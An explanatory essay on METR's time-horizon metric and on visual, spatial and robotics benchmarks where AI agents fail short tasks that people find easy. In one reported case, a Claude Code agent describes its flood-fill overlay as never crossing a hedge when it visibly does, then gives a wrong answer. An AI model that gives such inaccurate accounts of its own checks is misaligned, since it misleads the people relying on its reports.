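# Short tasks that people do easily and AI agents fail, and what they show about time-horizon metrics

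## What a time horizon measures and what it predicts for short tasks

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, taking an action such as running a command or clicking a button, receiving the result, and then taking the next action. Researchers often rate agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a non-profit research organisation, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against models' release dates is perhaps the best-known picture of AI progress. The best agents now have horizons of many hours on software tasks.

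Models of the same generation fail some tasks that take a person seconds or minutes. They lose track of a rope in a photograph, misjudge whether a car fits a gap, or keep clicking after the screen has changed. Some critics take these failures as evidence that task length captures only a narrow kind of ability. Whether they are right depends first on how METR calculates a horizon and what it implies for much shorter tasks.

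### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts from 170 tasks in three sets, nearly all of them software and research work. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. The team wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single steps in a developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. A one-minute task is to find a simple fact on Wikipedia, and an eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that speeds up a trading simulator, aiming for a thirtyfold gain. Software scores every attempt.

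METR then hired people and timed them doing the tasks. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 timed attempts and 2,529 hours of work, though the researchers had to estimate the times for 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

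These people came to each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a competent newcomer two hours. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task must also be a single piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could do them at the same time.

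The agents attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR recorded success or failure. The time that the agent itself takes plays no part. For each agent METR then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's length as measured by human timings, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and exp is the exponential function. Fitting the curve gives h and the slope, β. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is how many times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero and p is one half. The slope sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, with each doubling of t multiplying the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by exp(−β). If β were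 near zero, the curve would be almost flat, and a task's length would be little help in predicting whether the agent succeeds.

A slope β of about 0.6 agrees with METR's results. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. In the formula, a factor of four gives a slope of 0.69 and a factor of six gives 0.54. At 0.6, the odds of success fall by 45% each time task length doubles. METR's original method fits a separate slope for each agent, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

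Within METR's tasks, length predicts average success quite well. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of task length, they got an R² of about 0.8, meaning that length accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation. The fit is rougher in places, such as at one minute, where success rates jump as the tasks switch from SWAA to HCAST. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

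Tasks of equal length also differ greatly in how difficult they are for an agent. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, the agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore mostly reflects the mix of tasks, and only partly chance on each one.

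### Current readings

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Later models soon reached the upper limit of what the suite could measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours.

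| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range | METR |

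The first four rows predate a correction that METR made to its fitting procedure in March 2026. The later intervals are wide because METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to locate the point at which it fails half the time, and few such tasks remain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks are eight hours or longer, and METR timed people on only five of those. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR also produced figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but did not regard them as robust.

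Human task times are another source of error. METR's fit treats each one as exactly known, although it may come from a handful of attempts or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Individual horizons were less robust, since an error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

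METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as harder and harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Growth remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker at work that required judgment. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

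Two other figures are easily confused with METR's measurements. One is an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful recent models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, derived it from an index of general capability, so it is an extrapolation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the other, a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model must answer without first writing out any reasoning.

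### What the curve predicts for a 34-second task

None of this uncertainty matters much for short tasks. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, and a task takes a person 34 seconds, the time people needed per item in one test of simple visual questions. The horizon is about 1,270 times as long as the task, which is 10.31 doublings (log₂ 1,270 ≈ 10.31). Multiplying that by the slope gives 6.19, so the predicted probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(−6.19)), or 99.8%, which means about one failure in 490 such tasks.

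The predicted success rate changes little with the inputs. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from five to 66 hours, and the prediction is 99.6% at the bottom of that range and 99.95% at the top. Halving the slope to 0.3 lowers the prediction more, but only to 96%.

The last decimal of the predicted 99.8% is less reliable than this arithmetic suggests. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, those tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 99.8% therefore comes more from the shape of the logistic curve than from counted successes. A measured success rate of 98% on 34-second tasks would not count against the curve, but a rate of 50% would.

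If an agent attempts a hundred different 34-second tasks from the same population as METR's, the curve implies 0.2 failures on average and about a one-in-five chance of at least one failure. If the attempts were independent, the probability of five or more failures would be around two in a million. They are not quite independent, because an agent tends to succeed or fail at tasks in the same family together, and it may fail one particular task on every attempt. The 99.8% is an average over many tasks, and someone who looks for an exception will find one, so a single short task that an agent fails, even reliably, is compatible with a 12-hour horizon.

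By contrast, no plausible horizon or slope for such an agent can reconcile the curve with failure on half of a large and varied class of short tasks, so that class must lie outside the population of tasks the curve describes. The tasks under one minute in METR's suite test what a professional programmer knows, as in the question about the shell script. The short end of the curve therefore measures how reliably agents answer such questions. It gives very little information about how reliably they can follow a line across a picture, even if a person can do it in a few seconds.

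### Three strengths of the counterexample argument

People who cite failures on short tasks against the time horizon do not all draw the same conclusion from them. The argument comes in three strengths:

- (a) A long horizon does not mean that every shorter task is within the agent's reach.
- (b) Outside software, the time that people need does not order tasks by their difficulty for AI.
- (c) The time horizon tracks one narrow axis of ability and says little about general competence.

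METR accepts (a). Its FAQ says that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do all the intellectual tasks a person can do in two hours, because the suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR adds that AI capabilities are "jagged" relative to people's, and that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and lack a result that software can score. The 2025 paper already included the caution that a horizon is always specific to a domain, a set of tasks and a particular group of people.

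The dispute over (a) is therefore with some readers of the chart. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered such readers in May 2026, after the result for Claude Mythos Preview set off alarm on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objected that the chart does not show that the model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. His example was watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. One well-measured class of failures is enough to establish this point.

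Version (b) concerns the slope, and failures on short tasks alone cannot establish it. An agent could have a horizon of only 20 seconds in a visual domain, with the same slope of 0.6. It would pass about 39% of 34-second items, despite its 12-hour horizon on software, but items that take people longer would still be harder for it, just as with code. To show that length does not matter in a domain, one has to test tasks of many lengths within it and find that success hardly changes. METR reports very different horizons in other domains, along with similar exponential growth, as one would expect if (a) were true and (b) were often false. However, Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows that even within software, length can have little effect on success over a limited range.

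The boldest version, (c), has outspoken defenders. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He relies partly on differences between the tasks and real work that METR had itself listed: software scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require care with a scarce resource, and few penalize a mistake. Naam reaches a similar view from data on work inside AI companies. Models there succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's upward adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours.

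Naam finds a 33-fold gap for OpenAI, measured against the horizon he infers for current models from their capability scores. Part of this gap comes from whose working times are used. Employees who know their own code work much faster than METR's contractors, and the 5- to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues measured would explain much of the gap, but not all of it. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as novelty and a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on clean tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This finding is the main difficulty for (c). A measure that samples a narrow range of tasks can still carry information about others if ability in the two rises together, and a list of short tasks that agents fail today is not enough to show whether it does.

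## Counting, tracing and comparing in a picture

The 34-second task above comes from ActiveVision, an 85-question visual test that researchers at the University of Southern California described in July 2026. Each question involves counting, following a line or comparing shapes in a picture, and none requires expert knowledge. Three people got 96% of the questions right on average, while the best of six AI models got 11%. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, failed nearly all the questions, although they are successors to the model with the 12-hour horizon on software tasks.

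### One encoding and many glances

A multimodal model takes images as well as text. Before the model begins its answer, an encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts them into a sequence of tokens, the numerical units the model also uses for pieces of words. This sequence stays fixed while the model writes its reasoning and answer one token at a time. At each step, the model's attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the next token.

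People see sharply only in a small area around the point of gaze, so their eyes keep jumping around a picture, and what they have just seen affects where they look next. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ActiveVision, traces this idea to Alfred Yarbus. In his 1967 book *Eye Movements and Vision*, Yarbus showed that people's eyes take different routes over the same painting depending on what they are trying to find out.

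Some visual tasks take more than one look. People can see at a glance that a picture contains three or four objects, but to count fifteen they have to go through them one by one and remember which they have counted. To follow a rope through a tangle, they move along it while keeping track of their position and direction. To compare two irregular outlines in opposite corners, they look back and forth, because visual memory holds too little detail to do it in one pass. Experts have the same constraint. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding from chest radiography that radiologists never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed.

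A model could do something similar with a fixed encoding by shifting its attention among the image tokens as it reasons, but the evidence so far is that models do little of this. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks, attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens a model writes and then declines steadily, while attention to the model's own text keeps growing. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), smaller models attended to the image only intermittently while reasoning, and models whose attention to it lasted longer tended to reason better.

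These measurements require access to internal weights, so outsiders cannot make them on GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5. A correlation between attention and accuracy also does not show which causes which. A training experiment in *GazeVLM* (2026) gives somewhat stronger evidence. Models of four billion parameters learned to direct their attention to a chosen region of an image they had already encoded. They gained about four points on two tests with high-resolution images, without cropping the image or encoding it again. So the tokens already contained at least some useful detail that the models had not been using.

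A model that mostly works from its own early description of a picture will do well when a description can contain the answer. "A red car beside a hydrant" is enough for many questions, but a phrase that short cannot capture the arrangement of twenty randomly scattered dots, which have 190 pairwise spatial relations.

### The ActiveVision test

ActiveVision has 17 tasks with five pictures each. Five tasks involve scanning the whole picture and counting things, such as the separate fields of grassland in an aerial photograph or the closed loops in a heap of rope. Another five involve tracing, for example following footprints from stone to stone or listing the labelled points along a rope in order. The other seven involve comparison, such as counting the fabric patches whose outline matches a template or listing the segments in which two signal traces differ.

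A program first draws a diagram with random positions, outlines and curves, so that the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator, GPT-image-2, turns the diagram into a realistic photograph, and the model sees only the photograph. ActiveVision's *Active Vision Benchmark*, the design notes from an early release, lists the shortcuts that the tasks had to block. A model could summarize the picture in a single pass and then reason from the text, but the random geometry makes this difficult. It could also guess where a path ends from where it begins, so the designers added decoys and detours. They spread the correct answers evenly to stop a model from scoring well by always giving the most common one.

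An answer counts only if it matches exactly, so a list of eight labels with one wrong scores zero. The three human participants, working alone and at their own pace, were scored by the same rule and got 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%. They took 33.6 seconds per item on average, and between 31 and 69 minutes for the whole set. Their high scores also suggest that the stored answers match the pictures. If the image generator had added a loop or moved a crossing, the stored answer would have been wrong and people would have missed those items too.

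The table shows how many of the 85 items each model solved, according to Zhang and colleagues. The last three columns are for agents that could write and run code.

| Solver | Solved without tools | Solved with tools | Minutes per item with tools | Cost per item with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (average) | 81.7 (96.1%) | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (10.6%) | 32 (37.6%) | 12.5 | $2.74 |
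| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 (8.2%) | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 (5.9%) | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (4.7%) | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 (3.5%) | 43 (50.6%) | 13.9 | $7.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 (2.4%) | 21 (24.7%) | 14.7 | $4.23 |

Without tools, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, and on five tasks none of the six models solved any items. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the questions without the pictures. It got two of 85 right (2.4%), the same number it got with the pictures when its reasoning was off.

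METR's curve predicts almost no failures on tasks this short, but Claude Opus 4.8 failed 83 of 85. If the curve's slope of 0.6 also held for these pictures, GPT-5.5's score would imply a 50% horizon of about three seconds. That figure is only an illustration, because the slope comes from software tasks and ActiveVision was not designed to compare tasks of different lengths.

Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's overall success rate runs from roughly 6% to 19% and overlaps with those of most of the other models. A score of zero out of five on one task is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. The ActiveVision results therefore cannot show how these models rank or which of the tasks is hardest for them. The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance, even with only three people. A more serious limitation is that the pictures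 are synthetic. Zhang and colleagues accept this in order to have exact answers, and argue that the results are relevant more widely because the tasks involve operations that also occur in work such as inspecting wiring or counting cells.

More reasoning barely improved scores. GPT-5.5 answered two items correctly at its lowest effort setting and nine at its highest, where it cost nearly a hundred times as much per item and wrote an average of 22,500 tokens on each. Claude Fable 5 cost 31 times as much per item at high effort as at low and scored no better.

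### Patterns in the wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues pooled 18 runs without tools, covering five models at their various effort settings, and looked at how the answers went wrong.

On the counting tasks, the models undercounted, and by more as the pictures got more crowded. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports similar limits in simpler scenes. Models that answered directly were reliable up to about four objects, but beyond that accuracy varied widely from model to model. GPT-5 mini still gave exact counts about 80% of the time with seven objects. Claude Sonnet 5 kept that accuracy up to about 20 objects (confidence interval six to 50), and the two strongest Gemini models were still near 80% with 60, the most in the test.

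A model can find all the objects in a clean drawing and still miscount them, though in cluttered photographs it probably does overlook some. In a test described in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5% of the time. Shown one shape cropped from the scene, it correctly judged whether the shape belonged to a given class 95.9% of the time. When it had to count only the shapes of that class, it was right in 72% of scenes. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes a crowded scene in which GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes correctly, one by one, but gave counts in the same response that added up to 188. It produced a perfect list for 20 of 50 such scenes, but the counts it stated were wrong in 19 of those 20, even though a program counting the lines of its list would have got the right answer.

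The models went wrong much earlier when tracing. Three of the tasks call for an ordered list of what a curve passes or crosses. The shortest correct list has six entries, and the models usually made a mistake at the first or second. None of the 270 attempts (18 runs on 15 such pictures) was fully correct. Partial credit would have added very little, so strict scoring does not explain the zeros on these tasks.

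When comparing two panels, the models usually answered "same". On two tasks that involve naming the places where the panels differ, they missed between 73% and 100% of the real differences, depending on the run, and raised false alarms on at most 21% of the identical places. Reasoning made GPT-5.5 worse at finding differences, apparently because it led the model to make the safer guess of "same". GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the differences with no reasoning, 96% at low effort, and all of them at medium effort and above, where it also raised no false alarms.

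The claim that task length does not predict difficulty outside software probably does not hold within counting. More objects take people longer to count and also make the models' counts worse, though from a very low starting point. The tracing results don't show whether length matters, because success is already near zero on the shortest curves and has no room to fall on longer ones. Testing this would require curves with only two or three steps.

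### Agents that write their own vision code

METR rates agents that can run code, so its horizons are most fairly compared with results from models that have tools. Zhang and colleagues tested three such agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and with Fable 5. For each item, the agent got the picture, the question and an empty workspace where it could write programs and crop or enlarge parts of the image.

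All three agents did much better than the same models without tools. The gains were largest on the comparison tasks, because a program can cut out the template and measure it against each candidate. The agents solved between 43% and 66% of those items. Tracing remained difficult, with Codex solving one item of 25, the Opus 4.8 agent three and the Fable 5 agent ten. None solved any of the five rope-loop pictures.

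A Claude Code agent went wrong on one maze item even though its tools worked as intended. The picture shows a hedge maze with lettered openings around its border, and the task is to find which two openings a path connects. The agent first turned the picture into a black-and-white mask, with white for hedge and black for corridor. Part of one hedge lay in shadow, so its dark pixels came out black and left a gap in the mask. The agent then ran a flood fill, which starts at one point and spreads to every connected pixel of the same colour. The fill passed through the gap and joined openings D and F. The agent painted the filled region red on top of the picture, described the red as following the corridors and never crossing a hedge, and answered D–F, although the red visibly crossed the shadowed hedge.

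Codex made a comparable mistake with a sound piece of mathematics. The task was to count the enclosed regions in a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network whose strands meet only at beads, Euler's formula gives the number of enclosed regions as

regions = strands − beads + 1

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the correct answer was 10. The agent's colour filter mixed up the network and the stones, so the agent counted only 67 strands and 56 beads, which gives 12. The missing strands lowered the result almost as much as the missing beads raised it, and nothing in the arithmetic showed that the counts were wrong.

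Zhang and colleagues conclude that tools move the problem to the checking stage, where the agent needs the same perception it lacked before. The tool runs also complicate their account of the cause. Around half of the agents' tool calls dealt with images (18 of 34 per item for Codex), so these agents were no longer limited to one encoding of the picture and could look again as often as they chose. The maze agent had the decisive evidence and misread it. A single encoding may explain part of the failure, but some of it must lie in how the models interpret what they look at, or in how they choose where to look.

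The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item, about 25 times as long as a person, and the three runs together cost $1,241. Horizons are measured by the time a person needs, not the agent's time, so the Fable 5 agent, which solved 43 of 85 items, has a 50% horizon of about half a minute on this kind of task. That is much longer than three seconds, but still nearly three orders of magnitude below the several hours that current agents reach on software.

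### Newer models and a broader test

Nobody appears to have published an ActiveVision score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any later model. Astra's results on other visual tests vary widely from test to test.

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, ran six leading systems on 55 existing benchmarks in September 2026. Astra scored 82.7 on counting, compared with 94.0 for people, and 86.1 on fine discrimination between similar images, compared with 96.5. It matched people on questions about spatial relations in flat images, scoring 96.0 to their 95.8. Claude Fable 5, which solved three of ActiveVision's 85 items, scored 69.6 on counting in the same study, so the difficulty of ActiveVision cannot come from counting or comparing as such. It has to do with how crowded and irregular the pictures are, and how little of them a short description preserves.

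In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported far lower scores in *HumanSightBench*. Their benchmark has 2,876 questions, each answered correctly by three people working independently. Astra was the best of eight models with 65.6% overall, but it solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, even though the scoring accepted one correct answer in three attempts. Part of the reason is that Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, so this result does not contradict the score of 82.7 on counting benchmarks without that filter. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 10.7% of the same counting questions. Astra is clearly better, but it still fails most of a large set of counting questions that people find easy.

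AI models also fail short tasks that don't involve reading a picture. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate AI course at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, for questions that seemed easy to them and that leading chatbots got wrong in October 2025. The team tested 38 models on the 235 questions that remained after cleaning. Nearly half of the questions involve only text, such as repeating "12341234" exactly 31 times without spaces. About a third require generating an image, such as a calendar for a February with 29 days, and the other 43 are about a given picture.

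Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of the text questions and 67% of the picture questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 84% and 59%. Counting objects was again a weak point, and no model scored above 60% on the 21 questions that involved it. Access to code had mixed effects on the text questions, raising Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score by nine points and lowering GPT-5.4's by five. In the failures the researchers examined, the model had often written a correct program but copied the input into it wrongly, much as Codex had applied the right formula to the wrong number of beads.

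Blind-Spots-Bench is weaker evidence than ActiveVision of a gap between models and people, because Santelmo and colleagues did not test any people. The claim that the questions are easy rests on the judgment of the students and the team. But Blind-Spots-Bench is broad enough to support a comparison that ActiveVision is too small for. On the text questions, models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten established text benchmarks, also tended to do better. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the counterexample argument, in which ability on standard tests predicts little about anything else. The researchers did not make the same comparison for the picture questions.

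## Judging space, fit and what happens next

A viewer can answer any ActiveVision question by looking carefully enough at the picture. People also draw conclusions about things a picture does not show. A driver looks at two parked cars and judges whether a third would fit between them. Someone who sees a man stop chasing a bus can usually tell why he stopped. To make these judgments, the viewer combines what is visible with everyday knowledge of how big things are, how they move and what people want.

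### The Humanity's Sixth Sense benchmark

In October 2026, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues) tested this second step with 522 questions, 288 about photographs and 234 about video clips. Questions about time ask what has just happened, what is causing a movement, or what will happen next. Questions about space cover fit, reach, hidden objects and what someone else in the scene could see. Social questions cover people's intentions and roles. The rest are about context, meaning patterns and the consequences of a change. One of these asks for the hidden label on a beaker, which can be worked out because the labels on the neighbouring beakers go up in equal steps.

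Paid annotators wrote 3,466 questions, each with a reference answer and a list of points that a correct answer must contain. Three rounds of review cut these to 1,164, then 559, then 522. Reviewers rejected questions that a sharp close-up would answer, questions that need special expertise, and questions whose answer they could not agree on. Guo and colleagues do not mention removing questions because AI models answered them correctly, which is how HumanSightBench filtered its questions.

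People and models answered in their own words. Claude Opus 5 graded the models' answers against the reference, and an answer that missed any required point counted as wrong. When two models from other companies regraded a sample, all three graders agreed on 95% of the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each solver got right, according to Guo and colleagues.

| Solver | All | Time | Space | Social | Context |
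|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (20 annotators) | 93.1 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 55.2 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0 | 38.6 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 14.2 | 23.5 |
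| GPT-6 Astra without the picture or video | 6.6 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

The last row shows that the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers. Without the picture or video, Astra answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts, and most of its other correct answers were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

The social questions are the least secure part of the benchmark. In one, Astra had to pick the person paying least attention to a meeting. It chose a man looking at the camera, but the reference answer is a woman looking down. Guo and colleagues treat the results on beliefs and intentions as a measure of agreement with their annotators. Questions about space, such as whether two more books fit on a shelf, are much less a matter of opinion, and the gap between people and Astra is about as wide on those.

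Guo and colleagues say people make these judgments at a glance, but they do not report how long the 20 people took. The description can't be literally true for many of the videos, because the median clip lasts 76 seconds, a quarter of the clips last more than five minutes, and the longest runs for 28 minutes. The questions about photographs probably take people seconds, and on those Astra scored 55.6% while people scored 94.1%. But without timings, the questions can't be placed on METR's scale of task length, and nobody can calculate a time horizon from the results.

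The models scored an average of seven points lower on videos than on photographs. This may be because longer tasks are harder for them here too, or because most of the social questions, the hardest group for nearly every model, use videos. Scores also depend on how the model receives the videos. OpenAI's models received still frames, at most two per second and 500 in total. When Guo and colleagues cut the limit to ten frames, Astra's score on the videos fell from 51.7% to 33.8%.

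The scores have been rising quickly but unevenly. GPT-5.6 Sol was 63 points behind people, and Astra is 40 points behind. On the questions about space, Astra scores twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol scored only 31.2%, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol, before GPT-6.1 Sol reached 46.6%. In a separate run on the 27 questions about what a person or object can reach, Astra got 22% right at its highest reasoning effort and no more than 26% at any other setting. Claude Opus 5.5, which is well behind Astra overall, got 59%.

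### Mistaking the picture for the space

Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by their main cause. In 53% of them, the model misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. In 41%, it missed or misread something the scene only implied, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning about facts the model had right.

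The line between the first two categories is not sharp. Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the text of the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. The largest cause, missing the decisive cue, accounts for 21% of all failures, and Guo and colleagues count it under things implied. Many of those cues were in plain view. Counting all of these failures as misreadings would raise that category to about three quarters of the total and leave reasoning errors at 5%.

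One question about a photograph of a Walmart store shows how a model can see everything relevant and still misjudge the space. If the letter T in the store's sign fell straight down, would it land on the stop sign? Astra answered that it would, because the T is vertically aligned with the stop sign. The correct answer is no. An object's horizontal position in a photograph is roughly

x = f · X / Z

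where Z is the object's distance from the camera, X is how far it lies to the side of the camera's line of view, and f is a constant that depends on the lens. Suppose that the stop sign is 10 metres away and 2 metres to the right, and that the T is 50 metres away and 10 metres to the right. (These distances are made up.) X/Z is 0.2 for both, so they line up in the photograph. Falling changes only the height of the T, so it lands 50 metres from the camera, far behind the stop sign. To see this, a viewer has to judge the two distances from other cues, such as how large a stop sign normally is and where its post meets the ground.

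Mistaking an overlap in the picture for an alignment in space caused 9% of all failures, and 28% of those on questions about the consequences of a change, like this one. Misjudging size, distance or fit caused 12% of all failures, but 62% of those on whether things fit together and 56% of those on reach. In one example, the task is to say whether two more white books would fit on a shelf between a light blue book and a separator. Astra answered no because the blue book almost touches the separator. But there is free space further along the shelf, and to answer correctly, a model has to picture how pushing the books upright and to the left would make room for two more.

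These mistakes depend more on the question than on the model. On questions that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

Tools that let a model look again helped with some of these errors. Guo and colleagues ran four models as agents on 388 of the questions. Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%, with more than ten times as much reasoning per question. Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 28.4% to 35.8% and Astra's from 54.4% to 59.3%. In a typical example of improvement, Claude Opus 5 had to say which team had won in a 30-second rugby clip. It chose the wrong team in a single look. As an agent, it extracted frames, enlarged those from the seconds after the final whistle and identified the winners.

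Looking again with tools did not help the agents judge depth. Errors of size and fit fell from 137 to 105 across the four agents, but mistakes about overlap only went from 102 to 101, because enlarging a picture adds no information about depth. In one photograph, a light bulb hangs above a bald man, and the question is where it would land relative to his body if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered in all three attempts that the bulb would fall behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's horizontal position, drew a vertical line down from it and answered that the bulb would hit the man because the line crossed his head. It noted that a bulb half a metre behind him would miss, but dismissed that possibility because his forehead looked lit from the front. In fact, the light on his face did not fit that explanation, and the only sheen was on the top of his head.

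### Judgment and control in robots

An AI model that operates a robot has to make the same judgments and then act on them, so it can fail at either step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks for robot arms, walking robots, vehicles and drones. The model receives camera images and other readings, sends a command such as a target position for each joint, and gets new readings after the robot has moved. The simulation pauses while the model reasons, so the model isn't penalized for reasoning slowly. Software then checks the result, for example whether a mug is standing on the table and the gripper has let go of it.

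Astra completed 16 of the 84 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13, Kimi K3 completed two, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed one each. Together, the five models completed 21 different tasks, and all five failed the other 63. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the three-task difference between the top two means little.

These scores are weaker evidence about short tasks than those from Humanity's Sixth Sense, because Yang and colleagues give no human scores and have not shown that every task is possible with the controls provided. A person can close a drawer by hand in a moment, but might also struggle to do it by sending joint positions to a robot arm, and juggling a ball with a drone is not easy for anyone.

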